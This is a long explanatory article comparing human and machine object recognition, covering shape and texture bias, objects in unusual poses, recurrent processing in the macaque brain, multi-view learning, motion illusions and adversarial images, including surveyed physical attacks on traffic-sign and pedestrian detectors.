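Outlines are only part of an object's shape. A mug seen from above has an almost circular silhouette, and an observer needs its inner edges and shading to tell that it is hollow. Baker, Cutler and colleagues (2026), in *Three-dimensional shape cues affect human and artificial recognition systems differently*, point out that many tests of shape and texture have focused on the outer contour. To study inner contours, shading and the shadows that an object casts on itself, they gave computer models of objects the textures of other objects and produced 120,000 images from many viewpoints. As the title indicates, people and networks do not use these cues in the same way. Comparisons based on silhouettes miss this difference and remove information that people would normally use.

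Researchers can also isolate three-dimensional shape by showing an object as a sparse cloud of points with no surface. Santa Fe Institute's *Do deep learning models recognize 3D shapes in the same way humans* (2026) describes such a study by Shuhao Fu and colleagues. People did well even when the researchers thinned out the points, turned the object or disrupted its local geometry. A transformer came closer to the human results than a convolutional network did, apparently because it built up larger shapes from smaller ones in stages. Both networks had learned from three-dimensional shapes rather than photographs, so they could not have used texture as a shortcut.

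### Does different training produce shape-based recognition?

The usual explanation for texture bias is that texture is a shortcut feature. In ordinary photographs, fur with a certain pattern nearly always belongs to a cat. Nikolaus Kriegeskorte, a neuroscientist at Columbia University, told Quanta Magazine that far more pixels carry texture than lie on an object's boundary, and that a network's first layers detect small local features. Once a network has used texture to bring its loss close to zero, further training does little to teach it harder features.

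Faces provide a clean test. In *Efficient task generalization and humanlike face perception in models*, Lee, Ying and colleagues (2026) trained networks on photographs of faces, then tested whether they could tell faces apart by geometry alone. Training on photographs barely helped. Networks trained only on textureless faces, however, readily coped with textured ones. The photographs had contained the geometry, but the first networks could learn their task without using it.

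The 2025 study of cue suppression found a similar pattern across types of image. Networks for everyday photographs relied most on shape, those for medical images relied more on colour, and those for satellite and aerial images relied more on texture, as expected if networks learn whichever cue is most useful in their training data. More reliance on shape is therefore not always an improvement, since a field of wheat and a field of grass can have the same outline.

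Geirhos, Rubisch and colleagues repainted the ImageNet photographs in the styles of randomly chosen paintings, so that texture no longer predicted the label. Training a standard ResNet-50 on these pictures instead of the originals raised its shape bias from about 22% to 81%. But it named only about 60% of ordinary ImageNet photographs correctly, compared with 76% for the same design trained in the usual way. Training on both kinds of picture restored nearly all of the lost accuracy, but shape bias dropped to about a third. A final round of training on ordinary photographs made the network slightly more accurate than the original, but returned its shape bias to about the original level.

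Training on the repainted pictures also made networks more robust to many distortions, though not to blur. The variety of the training pictures, rather than the shape bias, may explain much of this improvement, because the network that went back to training on ordinary photographs kept its gain in accuracy without the shape bias.

Training networks on a mixture of sharp and blurred photographs makes them much better at recognising blurred objects, but it increases their shape bias only slightly, even though blur removes fine texture and leaves the rough outline. The networks also still fail tests that depend on how the parts of an object are arranged. More varied damage to the training images may work better. A poster by Connor Parde, in the Vision Sciences Society's *Object Recognition* (2026) session, reports that training on degraded images helps to align convolutional networks with people.

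Newborns see a blurred, low-contrast world with weak colours, and their vision improves over years. In *Adopting a human developmental visual diet yields robust, shape-based AI vision*, Lu, Thorat and colleagues (2025) used decades of measurements of this process to design a training schedule for neural networks. The training images start out as a newborn might see them, then gain sharpness, contrast and colour in step with human development. The resulting networks relied on shape more than any other network in the comparison, including much larger ones trained on far more data. They were also better at finding abstract shapes in cluttered backgrounds and more robust to distortion.

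This is good evidence that ordinary designs can learn to prefer shape without enormous datasets. It is weaker evidence about how infants learn to do so. The schedule imitates the quality of a baby's vision, but babies also move around, handle objects and watch them turn, and any of these might also teach them to rely on shape.

Scaling up is another way to increase a model's shape bias. *Scaling Vision Transformers to 22 Billion Parameters* (Dehghani, Djolonga and colleagues, 2023) reported a shape bias of 87% for a transformer trained on about four billion images, not far below the human figure of 96%.

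The experiments make it unlikely that texture bias is built into the networks' design. A network that prefers shape to texture may still recognise a cat by its ear and tail instead of by the whole animal, and the evidence on overall arrangement is more mixed. Training on repainted and blurred pictures did little to make networks use it. The networks that do well on visual anagrams differ from older ones in their design, training task and amount of data, so nobody yet knows which of these explains their success.

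### From silhouettes to pedestrians in fog

Much of the coverage of the New York study moved quickly from recognising cats to road traffic, although the experiment did not test road scenes, vision in fog or autonomous driving. Voss writes that a network with a good ImageNet score may still miss a partly hidden pedestrian or a car in fog, because such scenes force it to rely on overall form. Spektrum also contrasts human vision in fog with the networks' mistakes, and ntv's *KI scheitert oft an simplen Silhouetten* (2026) asks whether the finding is a problem for autonomous driving.

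Fog weakens both an object's outline and its texture. Droplets scatter light, which lays a pale haze over the scene and reduces the contrast between an object and its background, more so with distance. A black silhouette on a plain background also lacks texture, but it has the strongest outline possible. A network might therefore recognise objects in fog but not in silhouette, or the reverse.

Partly hidden objects resemble silhouettes even less. A parked van covers part of a pedestrian's outline but leaves the visible clothing and skin unchanged. A network that relies on local features could cope with this better than one that needs the complete outline. On the LAION-C pictures covered with stickers, the best network was much more accurate than people, although it may have relied on the background.

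The New York team tested only classification, while a driverless car also depends on detection and tracking. Developers can train its detector on pictures of roads in bad weather, and many driverless cars carry sensors other than cameras.

When York University announced Baker and Elder's results in 2022, it warned that the networks' shortcuts could be dangerous in real-world use. Elder reasoned that vehicles, cyclists and pedestrians in a busy street block one another from view, so the eye receives a jumble of fragments and the brain has to work out which belong together. A system that responds to each fragment separately could get the number or position of people wrong. Insensitivity to arrangement might cause harm in this way, but the supporting data come only from tests with animal silhouettes.

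A direct test would use a detector from an actual vehicle and pedestrians in fog of measured density. Researchers could change the pedestrians' clothing in some scenes and their outlines in others, for instance with a large box or an umbrella, and record how far away the pedestrians were when the detector and human drivers first detected them. If changing the outlines delayed the drivers and changing the clothing delayed the detector, the laboratory difference would have carried over to the road.

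## Objects in unusual poses: what extra viewing time gives people

In the Tübingen experiments of 2018 and 2021, people saw each picture for only 200 milliseconds, and the researchers noted that more time might have helped. Extra time does help with objects turned to odd angles, which people can name almost perfectly, but only if they can look for long enough. Photographs usually show chairs upright and airliners flying level, so networks are trained on few other views.

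### The rotated-objects experiment

Ollikka, Abbas and colleagues (2024), in *A comparison between humans and AI at recognizing objects in unusual poses*, used 3D models of objects from 51 ImageNet categories, including a cannon, a canoe and a violin. They rendered each object upright and in 180 random rotations, with no background to give a clue. They ran the pictures through EfficientNet, the Noisy Student network that did so well in the 2021 Tübingen comparison. For each object they kept the upright view, one rotated view that EfficientNet recognised and one that it didn't. EfficientNet recognised six of the objects in every rotation, so these had no misrecognised view to include, and the final set had 147 pictures instead of 153.

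Each question offered two labels, the correct one and one of EfficientNet's incorrect predictions. For one picture of the cannon, for example, the wrong label was "hourglass". Twelve people saw each picture for 40 milliseconds and another twelve saw it for 150. A flickering coloured checkerboard then masked the picture for half a second before the labels appeared. Afterwards, everyone answered the same questions again with no time limit and no mask, taking an average of two seconds per question.

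The team put the same questions to five vision networks, six multimodal models and SigLIP, a network that scores how well a caption fits an image. The table shows the percentage of correct answers, and guessing would give 50%.

| Observer | Upright | Rotated |
|---|---|---|
| People, no time limit | 98.0 | 98.9 |
| People, 150 milliseconds | 98.0 | 88.4 |
| People, 40 milliseconds | 90.2 | 69.8 |
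| Five vision networks, average | 99.6 | 67.1 |
| SWAG, the best of the five | 100 | 70.1 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 100 | 97.7 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 98.0 | 96.6 |
| GPT-4o | 100 | 84.8 |
| SigLIP | 98.0 | 84.0 |
| GPT-4 Vision | 100 | 79.7 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 94.1 | 62.5 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 92.2 | 45.8 |

Lucky guesses hide much of the difference because there were only two labels to choose from. An observer who recognises a share r of the objects and guesses on the rest should score r + (1 − r)/2 on average. By this formula, people recognised about 98% of the rotated objects with no time limit, 77% after 150 milliseconds and 40% after 40 milliseconds, while the vision networks recognised about 34%. These figures are rough because the formula assumes that an observer who guesses is equally likely to pick either label, and the team had picked many of the wrong labels because a network tended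 to choose them.

The choice of pictures also put the networks at a disadvantage, which exaggerates the gap between them and people. EfficientNet had failed on nearly half of the rotated pictures in the test, but it fails on only about 14.5% of random poses. A gap remains even on the rotated pictures that EfficientNet had got right, where the five networks averaged 80% and people with no time limit were still nearly perfect.

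Gemini 1.5 was the exception, doing about as well as people with unlimited time. Ollikka and colleagues suggest that multimodal models may, like people, reconsider a picture in light of the two labels. Gemini's training data may also have contained more rotated objects, or even these objects, since the 3D models of them were available online. Google has published too little about the training to settle this. The tested models date from 2024, so their scores are weak evidence about current systems, but Gemini's result shows that a machine could already match people on this test.

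### What the brief-viewing result implies

People who saw a rotated object for 40 milliseconds did about as well as the best vision network. The experiment supports only part of the explanation that a short glance limits the brain to a single forward pass, like a network's, and that people's advantage comes from what the brain does after that pass.

People need more time to recognize rotated objects than upright ones. In Ollikka and colleagues' experiment, increasing viewing time from 40 to 150 milliseconds raised scores by 19 points for rotated objects and 8 for upright ones. Eye movements can explain little of this gain, because 150 milliseconds is barely enough time to begin one. The further gain with unlimited time is harder to interpret, because people could look around the object and compare it with the labels, and were seeing the picture for the second time. The researchers expected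 the earlier glimpse to make a negligible difference.

People limited to a glance were as accurate as the networks but made different mistakes, so they are not simply feedforward networks. The networks got 54% of the pictures that had fooled EfficientNet right, and did much better on the other rotated pictures. People did about equally well on both sets, even after 40 milliseconds. The networks' errors were also more consistent with one another's than with people's. All the networks took a stretcher for a matchstick, perhaps because its legs look like matches, while most people recognised it from its overall structure. People had trouble with a jellyfish, whose outline could be that of a lampshade, but the networks recognised it, probably from the pattern on its body.

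In 1985 Pierre Jolicoeur found that the time people take to name a sketched object grows in proportion to its rotation from upright. The delay alone doesn't show what the brain does with the extra time. It may be gathering evidence, since fine detail reaches the visual cortex later than coarse shape and a longer look averages out noise. Or it may be using recurrent processing, either within the visual areas or between them and other parts of the brain. These explanations can both be true, because recurrent circuits are one way to accumulate evidence.

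### Late answers in the monkey brain

The most detailed evidence for recurrent processing comes from macaques. Kar, Kubilius and colleagues (2019), in *Evidence that recurrent circuits are critical*, first looked for pictures that monkeys recognise and a feedforward network does not. Two macaques saw 1,320 pictures of ten kinds of object, such as bears, cars and chairs, for 100 milliseconds each. In most pictures, the object appeared at a random angle, size and position on an unrelated background. After each picture, the monkey chose between two objects by looking at one.

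The researchers gave AlexNet the same task. They found 266 "challenge" images, on which the monkeys did far better than AlexNet, and 149 "control" images, on which both did about equally well. In the same test, 88 people took about 25 milliseconds longer to respond to challenge images than to control images.

The team then recorded from 424 sites in the monkeys' inferior temporal cortex (IT). They divided the activity into 10-millisecond slices and trained simple classifiers to identify the object from each slice. A picture's "object solution time" was the moment when a classifier became as accurate as the monkeys. The median was 115 milliseconds for control images and 145 for challenge images.

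IT neurons started responding to both kinds of image at the same time, so a late signal from the eye cannot explain this 30-millisecond delay. The delay was still about 24 milliseconds after the team equalised low-level properties such as brightness and contrast. It also appeared when the monkeys looked at the pictures without a task, and in recordings from two other monkeys that had never learned the task, so the extra processing seems to be automatic.

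AlexNet also predicted the early activity much better than the late activity. Its units accounted for 44% of the explainable variation in IT responses at around 100 milliseconds, but less than 20% by the time many of the challenge images were solved. In a separate test, a mask shown after a brief presentation hurt performance more on challenge images than on control images. The difference disappeared when the image stayed on for 267 milliseconds.

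These results are consistent with recurrent processing but do not show where in the brain it happens. The researchers estimate that 30 milliseconds allows at least two more stages of processing. The signals might circulate within IT, travel back to earlier visual areas or detour through another part of the brain.

Kar and DiCarlo (2021), in *Fast Recurrent Processing via Ventrolateral Prefrontal Cortex*, tested one such detour by using a drug to silence parts of the ventrolateral prefrontal cortex, a region at the front of the brain, while monkeys identified objects. IT activity more than 150 milliseconds after a picture appeared then carried less information about the object, and the monkeys got more of the late-solved pictures wrong. Both their IT activity and their choices became more like those of a feedforward network. This is much stronger evidence than a delay, because it shows that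 removing a source of feedback removes part of the ability to identify objects.

Wehrheim and Kar (2026), in *Evidence that Ventrolateral Prefrontal Cortex Is Not a Readout of the Ventral Stream*, tested whether the prefrontal area simply reads out the answer from IT, recording from 437 IT neurons and 234 prefrontal neurons in two macaques. A readout's activity should match the monkeys' choices better than IT activity does, but the prefrontal activity did not. It still accounted for about 10% of the variation in IT responses, and for much more in late-solved pictures than in early-solved ones. When the researchers removed this shared variation from the IT data, they could identify the objects less accurately from what remained. Unlike silencing the area, this analysis cannot show which area influences the other.

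Human brain recordings also show effects of recurrence, though less directly. *Recurrence affects the geometry of visual representations across the ventral visual stream* combined electrical recordings from 31 people with brain scans of 27. Recurrent activity affected early visual cortex first and then an area that responds to objects. In that second area, it shifted the represented features from medium to high complexity.

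Applying these recordings to unusual poses is still an inference. Kar and colleagues checked which properties of a picture predicted its solution time. Object size, occlusion and distance from the centre of gaze had weak effects, and they do not list rotation among the significant predictors. The gap between the monkeys' and AlexNet's performance was a better predictor than any single property. So monkeys need extra time for pictures that are hard for AlexNet, but nobody has shown that turning an object upside down is enough on its own to lengthen the solution time in IT.

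### What feedforward networks can do without feedback

The 2019 experiment also gives a reason to doubt that feedback is indispensable. Kar and colleagues tested networks with more than 20 layers, compared with AlexNet's eight. The deeper networks solved many of the challenge images and predicted late IT activity somewhat better, as did a small recurrent network. Monkeys took even longer to recognize the images that the deeper networks still got wrong. The researchers suggest that extra layers partly substitute for the brain's repeated processing.

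Doshi, Konkle and Alvarez (2025) made this argument in *A feedforward mechanism for human-like contour integration*, using the contour-finding networks mentioned earlier. Many researchers had thought that finding contours needed feedback or sideways connections. Each picture contained a grid of 256 small striped patches. In half the pictures, 12 patches lined up to form a curve, and the rest pointed in random directions. A classifier that used the features of an AlexNet trained only on ImageNet detected the curve with at most 68% accuracy. Training the whole network on the task raised accuracy to 94.3%.

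To find which part of the design made this possible, the researchers built versions of AlexNet in which even the later layers used only small regions of the image. These networks recognized objects nearly as well as AlexNet, but with the same readout from the last convolutional layer they detected only 52 to 71% of the curves, against 89% for the original. In another control, the researchers shifted the patches out of line but kept them close together and similarly tilted. Accuracy fell to near chance, so the network had relied on the alignment.

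The team also compared the networks with 78 people on 1,000 pairs of pictures. A network trained on all kinds of curve predicted poorly which pairs people would find hard (a correlation of 0.19), and it did better than people on the most sharply bent curves. Another network, trained only on curves that bend by 20 degrees from one patch to the next, reached a correlation of 0.77, close to the limit of 0.79 set by noise in the human answers. The researchers had expected training on straight lines to give the best match. They chose 20 degrees after trying 16 training angles, so the 0.77 is probably slightly too high, but they did not train the network on human answers.

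Doshi and colleagues still see a role for feedback in the brain. They propose that sideways and feedback connections strengthen the response to likely pieces of a contour, and that the forward pass assembles the whole. Their networks also needed training on the contour task itself, which people do not. Finding a line among striped patches is also very different from recognising a violin seen end-on.

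### Learning from several views

*Human-level 3D shape perception emerges from multi-view learning* (Bonnen, Malik and Kanazawa, 2026) uses an existing test that is closer to the problem of unusual poses. People see two pictures of the same object from different angles and one of a different object, and pick the odd one out. The objects ranged from chairs and cars to abstract shapes, so knowing an object's name was often no help. More than 300 people completed about 25,000 trials.

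The network, VGGT, is a transformer that learned from sets of pictures of the same scene taken from different places. Its training task was to work out where each camera had been and how far away each point in the scene was. For every pixel it also had to state a confidence. In simplified form, the loss for a pixel is

loss = c × e − α log c

where e is the error in the estimated distance, c is the stated confidence and α is a constant. High confidence makes errors expensive, but low confidence carries a penalty of its own. For a given error the loss is lowest when c = α/e, so training pushes the network to be confident where it expects to be accurate.

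Bonnen and colleagues used this confidence to test VGGT without further training. They gave it the three pictures two at a time. Its confidence is high when both pictures show the same object, because the two views can be fitted together in space, and lower when they show different objects. The researchers took the picture whose pairings had the lowest confidence as VGGT's answer for the odd one out.

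On a scale where guessing scores 0 and perfection 100, VGGT scored 83.0 and people scored 78.9, but the difference was not statistically significant. DINOv2, a large network trained on separate pictures, scored 28.5. Since VGGT uses DINOv2 as its first stage, much of the information needed for the task must already be in DINOv2's output. VGGT's later layers had learned how to relate one view to another. The three other multi-view networks tested did not reach human accuracy, so training on several views is not enough by itself.

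VGGT's behaviour also resembled people's in some ways. People were more accurate on trials where the model was more confident, and they took longer, up to 4.2 seconds instead of 3.2, on trials where the correct answer emerged only in its later layers. Both correlations were about 0.8, but they were calculated from averages over groups of trials, which hides most of the noise. With confidence held constant, the correlation between layer and response time was real but weak, at about 0.16. Bonnen and colleagues accept that the match may only reflect how hard each trial was. People also move their eyes back and forth between the pictures, while VGGT processes each pair in a single pass.

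A conference abstract of the same work describes the camera positions as self-motion cues, like those people get from moving around. The comparison is loose because people feel their own movement, whereas VGGT learned from positions on a common map of each scene and from measured distances, which eyes don't provide. The result is still good evidence that a network can relate unfamiliar views of an object without feedback and without practice on the test. It does not show that feedback is useless, or that the same network could name the object.

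### Illusions that depend on what came before

In all of these experiments, the networks received still pictures. A laboratory that Kar now leads at York University in Toronto studies how vision depends on what an observer has just seen. If someone watches movement in one direction for a while, a stationary object that appears afterwards seems displaced in the opposite direction. Yakubovskaya, Ramezanpour and colleagues (2026), in *The macaque IT cortex but not current artificial vision networks encode object position*, used this illusion to compare people, monkeys and networks.

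*Optical Illusion Exposes Blind Spot in AI Vision* (Neuroscience News, October 2026) describes a published study in which people and macaques viewed continuous motion and then a stationary target. People reported that the target had shifted. Recordings from the macaques' inferior temporal (IT) cortex showed that the position encoded there shifted in the same direction, although the image had not changed. The positions encoded in standard vision networks did not shift.

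A network that handles each picture separately keeps nothing from one picture to the next, so by design earlier motion cannot affect its answer. Only networks that process video can really be tested, and the laboratory's own findings on these are mixed. The title of an earlier conference abstract, *Motion adaptation induced object position bias in macaque IT and SlowFast video recognition models*, attributes a similar bias to SlowFast, which processes video at two frame rates. Neuroscience News does not name the networks in the later study or give the size of the shift, so it is unclear from its account whether the two results conflict.

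Other work suggests that some video networks do use the past. Chuaqui, Dunnhofer and Kar (2026), in *IT Duration Coding Reflects Stimulus History, and Video ANNs Qualitatively Approximate This Computation*, found that how IT represents duration depends on what came before, and that video networks roughly reproduce this. *Motion-Dependent Object Perception Reveals Limits of Current Video Neural Networks* reports that people judge an object's position and size better when it moves. Movement didn't help networks for still images, but it did help several video networks. The networks that best matched recordings from macaque IT also came closest to people's behaviour.

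People who experience the illusion misjudge the position of a stationary object, whereas the networks located it correctly. Neuroscience News nevertheless presents the illusion as a step towards machines that work safely alongside people. Adaptation may well help the brain use its resources efficiently, and a machine that shared the illusion might be easier for people to understand, but the experiment did not test either benefit.

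### What time, feedback and movement could add to video

A car's camera can capture an object over many frames. At 30 frames per second, it records about one frame in 40 milliseconds and 60 in two seconds. But a car travelling at 50 kilometres an hour covers 28 metres in two seconds, compared with about two metres in 150 milliseconds. A driver or machine that needs two seconds to recognise an overturned motorcycle may recognise it too late.

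More frames also don't help if they all lead to the same mistake. A network that misidentifies the motorcycle because of its pose will probably do so again a thirtieth of a second later. The system benefits from the extra time only if it processes the picture further or gets a different view.

Feedback is one way to process an image further. A recurrent network could reuse the same layers and take additional steps only on difficult frames, while a deeper feedforward network runs all its layers on every frame. Feedback could therefore save computing power in a vehicle. But when Ollikka and colleagues reviewed existing recurrent networks, they knew of none that had been tested on unusual poses, so it is unknown whether feedback would close the gap between people and machines.

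As a car passes a fallen motorcycle, its cameras record the motorcycle from several sides, and a network trained like VGGT might combine those views. The network might also detect something solid in the lane without identifying it, which is enough reason to brake. Movement helps least when the car drives straight at the motorcycle, because the image grows but the viewing angle hardly changes. Bonnen and colleagues tested isolated objects seen from clearly different angles, so their result does not show how much such similar views would help.

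## Images altered to fool a network

An adversarial image is one that somebody has deliberately altered so that a network misreads it but a person usually does not. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) gives the standard example, a photograph of a panda changed by less than an ordinary image file can record. GoogLeNet, one of the networks that people later outperformed on noisy photographs, labelled the altered image a gibbon.

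### How tiny changes add up

A classifier much simpler than any modern network shows how this can happen. It multiplies each input by a weight and adds up the results. A positive total means "stop sign" and a negative one means "something else". Suppose it has 10,000 inputs, each a brightness between 0 and 1, and the weights have an average absolute value of 0.1. Now shift every input by 0.01, upwards if its weight is positive and downwards if its weight is negative. Every shift raises the score, and together they raise it by

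10,000 × 0.01 × 0.1 = 10

A shift of 0.01 is about 2.5 levels on the usual scale of 0 to 255, which few people would notice. But it raises a score of −5 to +5. The probability of "stop sign", calculated with the usual formula 1/(1 + e⁻ˢ), where s is the score, rises from 0.7% to 99.3%.

Shifts of the same size in random directions would mostly cancel out. If all the weights have the same absolute value, the score would typically move by only about 0.1, a hundredth as much. A network can therefore classify images with random noise correctly and still fail on an adversarial image. When Goodfellow and colleagues trained a network on randomly altered digits, it still got nearly 90% of adversarial ones wrong, about as many as without that training.

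The example takes the weights as given and does not explain why training would produce weights that are so easy to exploit. It also leaves out the non-linearity of deep networks, which set negative totals to zero at many points, so the effect of one pixel depends on the others. Goodfellow and colleagues argued that networks are close enough to linear for the same reasoning to apply. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested this assumption and found that networks were unusually non-linear in the direction of an adversarial change. *Verifying the Causes of Adversarial Examples* (2020) adds that some linear classifiers are not vulnerable at all, so adding up small changes can be only part of the explanation.

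### Features that mean nothing to people

Training rewards any cue that predicts the label, which is the usual explanation of texture bias. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) extended this explanation to patterns that people cannot make out. In a task with two labels, y = +1 and y = −1, a feature f assigns a number f(x) to each image x. The feature is useful if the average of y × f(x) is positive. It is robust if that average stays positive even when an attacker makes the most damaging small change to every image. A non-robust feature is useful but fails this second test.

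In their main experiment, the researchers altered each training picture slightly so that an ordinary network classified it as another, randomly chosen category, then gave it that category as its label. A picture of a dog might now be labelled "cat", although a person would still see only a dog. They trained new networks on these pictures and tested them on normal, correctly labelled ones. The networks got 63.3% right on CIFAR-10, a set of tiny pictures in ten categories, and 87.9% on a simplified version of ImageNet. Networks trained on the original pictures got 95.3% and 96.6%.

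The visible objects did not match the labels, so the new network could hardly have learned this from what people see in the pictures. A harsher version gave every category one fixed wrong label, so the visible features consistently pointed to the wrong answer. Accuracy on normal pictures was still 43.7% and 64.4%. The researchers also built training pictures that mainly contained the features used by a robust network. Ordinary training on those pictures produced a network fairly resistant to attack.

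This is strong evidence that non-robust features exist and that networks use them. It also helps explain why an image made to fool one network often fools another, since both may have learned the same features. It does not show that all adversarial images work this way, as Ilyas and colleagues acknowledge. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) distinguishes adversarial images that exploit a blind spot in one particular network. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) disputes the word "features", arguing that a really useful feature should help a network learn good general representations, not just help with the original labelling task.

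A rival account attributes this vulnerability to superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has units by having features share units. Activating one feature then slightly activates others, which is called interference. Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, propose that an attacker activates many interfering features a little, and the effects add up much as in the linear example. In their experiments, small artificial networks with more superposition were more vulnerable, and training for robustness reduced superposition. They could test only the second finding in a real image network, and only indirectly.

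The two accounts may fit together. According to *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (2026), training for robustness makes a network drop its non-robust features, and having fewer features to store reduces interference. On an artificial dataset where the researchers had chosen which features were robust, the network dropped exactly the non-robust ones.

### Effects on people

Adversarial images can also mislead people. In *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018) designed alterations to fool ten networks at once. They blurred the networks' input to imitate the eye's weak peripheral vision. They then showed the altered pictures to 38 people for 63 or 71 milliseconds, followed by masks, and asked them to choose between two answers, such as "cat" and "dog". The alterations were noticeable, changing pixels by up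 to 32 of 255 brightness levels. As a control, the team turned each alteration upside down before adding it to the picture, which kept its strength but meant it no longer matched the image.

People made more mistakes with the fitted alterations than with the upside-down ones. In another test, people had to choose between two wrong answers, such as "cat" and "dog" for an aeroplane altered towards "dog". They chose the targeted answer more than half the time, so the alterations pushed them towards a particular answer as well as spoiling the picture. With no time limit, people generally recognised the original object.

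Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues (2023), in *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception*, found a small effect even when people had unlimited time to look. Participants saw two altered versions of the same picture, such as an omelette, and chose the one that looked more like a cat. When the alterations changed each pixel value by at most 2 levels, people's choices followed them on 52% of trials, where chance is 50%. A network not used to design the alterations followed them on 85.3%. With nearly 400 participants, the human effect is statistically reliable, but it is too small for anyone to notice in daily life.

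Alterations can have much larger effects on people when they are made using a network trained to resist attack. In *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*, Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023) showed people altered pictures for 200 milliseconds and asked them to choose among nine animal categories. At the highest strength they focused on, about 90% of answers no longer matched the original animal. Alterations of equal strength from an ordinary network had little effect. Fooling people still took about twice the strength needed to fool a comparable robust network. Changes this strong may also have added visible parts of another animal to the picture, so it is debatable whether people misread it.

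Researchers disagree about how similarly people and networks respond to these images. *Humans can decipher adversarial images* reports that people can often guess which label a machine will give, even for pictures that look like television static. *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?* attributes much of this to educated guesses from colour and other superficial cues. It reports that agreement fell to near chance once the experiments controlled for such factors. The upside-down control and the paired pictures are harder to explain as guessing. They support the view that people and networks differ in degree, though the difference is very large for the subtle changes that fool ordinary networks.

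### Adversarial training and its cost

The main defence is adversarial training. For each training picture, the computer first looks for the small alteration that most increases the network's loss, then adjusts the weights to reduce the loss on that altered picture. In symbols, training looks for the weights that minimise

average over training pictures of max L(x + δ, y)

where L is the loss, y is the correct label, and the maximum is over every alteration δ within a fixed limit. The search is expensive. A common version makes each training step about nine times as costly, according to Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*.

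Adversarial training also usually lowers accuracy on unaltered pictures, as expected if it makes networks give up useful but fragile features. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) measured this loss for 186 networks published up to 2024. The most robust CIFAR-10 network got 93.6% of unaltered pictures right, and 75.3% when an attack could change each pixel value by up to 8 levels. The best ordinary network gets 99.5% of unaltered pictures right. On ImageNet, where the limit was 4 levels, 30 robust networks averaged 73.1% on unaltered pictures and 46.7% under attack. Ordinary networks of the same designs scored 8.5 points higher on unaltered pictures.

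A perfect score on attacked pictures may be the wrong target for a network. From a small test with people, Bartoldson and colleagues estimated that humans would get about 90% of attacked CIFAR-10 pictures right, because about a tenth of the pictures no longer fit their original label. The best network scores perhaps 15 points lower. The researchers estimated that closing the gap with current methods would take about 10³⁰ calculations, or some 3,000 years on 25,000 high-end chips.

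The protection is also narrow. In the 2021 Tübingen comparison, adversarially trained networks became more vulnerable to other changes, such as rotation. *A New Kind of Adversarial Example* (Borji, 2026) describes the opposite failure, in which a network still gives the correct label to a picture that has been turned into coloured noise. Adversarial training did not prevent this. Only five people were tested on whether they could still recognise the pictures.

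### Pictures that make robust networks disagree

In *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026) tested whether networks that resist attack also categorize images as people do. They used controversial stimuli, which are pictures designed to make two networks give different answers. They tested four adversarially trained networks, two convolutional and two transformers. For each picture, they picked two of the networks and two categories, such as "lion" and "race car", then searched the output of an image generator for a picture that one network confidently classified as a lion and the other as a race car.

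The 1,008 pictures covered eight categories and six pairs of networks, with three pictures per combination. Sixty people each judged 168 pictures without a time limit, choosing between the two labels and rating their confidence. Ten people judged each picture. The table shows how often each predictor matched an individual person's answer.

| Predictor | Match with a person's answer (%) |
|---|---|
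| Majority of the other nine people | 85.9 |
| One other person, on average | 81.3 |
| 17 other robust networks, on average | 67.3 |
| The four main networks, on pictures made with other networks | 64.6–72.0 |
| The four main networks, on pictures made to target them | 48.6–51.3 |

The last row looks worst for the networks, partly because of the experiment's design. The two networks compared on each picture always disagree, so every human answer matches one and contradicts the other, and the average across the four networks has to be 50%. But the design did not force all four to score about the same. When Reznik and colleagues simulated observers who shared one network's preferences, that network matched them about 86 to 88% of the time. The result therefore shows that none of the four was clearly closer to people than the others, even on pictures where all ten people agreed.

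The 17 additional networks provide better evidence of a general gap, because nobody had used them to make or select the pictures. Each matched people's answers 60.7 to 73.2% of the time, much less often than people matched each other. More robust networks did not match people better.

The team selected the pictures because networks disagreed about them, and many show odd, ambiguous forms, so they are not representative of everyday scenes. Adversarial training constrains a network's answers only for pictures close to those it was trained on, and the selected pictures are further away. The findings are therefore compatible with those of Gaziv and colleagues. A robust network can share some of people's sensitivities and still place the boundary between lion and race car somewhere else.

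### Altered signs and clothing

An attacker working on a computer can set every pixel of an image, but a printed pattern on a street has to work despite camera noise and changes in distance, angle and light. Some printed patterns still fool networks. *Multi-Task Consistency-based Detection of Adversarial Attacks* (2026) describes a test in which a vehicle with a front camera approached an altered stop sign from 50 metres away. The sign fooled the object detector at 25 and 20 metres. A second network, which outlined objects in the same camera's images, still found the sign at those distances, and the disagreement between the two exposed the attack. But the pattern targeted only the detector, so the test does not show what would happen if an attacker targeted both networks.

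Other tests were less like normal driving. *Distilling Vision-Language Models for Robust Traffic Sign Perception in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) tested classifiers on a speed-limit sign with printed strips on it, photographed from 0.76 to 4.58 metres away. Four ordinary classifiers read the sign correctly in 6 of 16 cases, and hardened versions did so in 12. The strips were designed to fool other networks, so an attacker with access to the hardened ones might do better. In *Towards Universal Physical Adversarial Attacks* (2026), camouflage fooled networks in about 66 to 73% of physical tests, but the vehicle was a 1:18 scale model.

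Kühr, Yildirim and colleagues (2026), in *The Spectrum Strikes Back*, used near-infrared light, which people cannot see, to make networks misread traffic signs. They tested 12 networks at up to 20 metres and report high success rates. Researchers have also designed patterned clothing that hides its wearer from person detectors, taking movement and folds in the cloth into account. *AdvScene* (2026), which reviews this work, describes the evaluation of physical attacks as still limited, so the risk that such clothing poses in front of a moving car is uncertain.

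An attack that fools a detector in one frame may not fool the vehicle. *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (2024) found that commercial systems commonly keep a detected sign in memory until the car passes it. To hide the sign, an attack has to succeed at every moment when the system could have detected it. If an attack worked in 80% of frames and the frames were independent, it would hide a sign for ten frames in a row only about 11% of the time. Real frames are not independent, because the same pattern tends to cause the same mistake, so the true figure would be higher. Memory could also help an attacker who wants the car to detect a sign that isn't there, since one false detection might persist.

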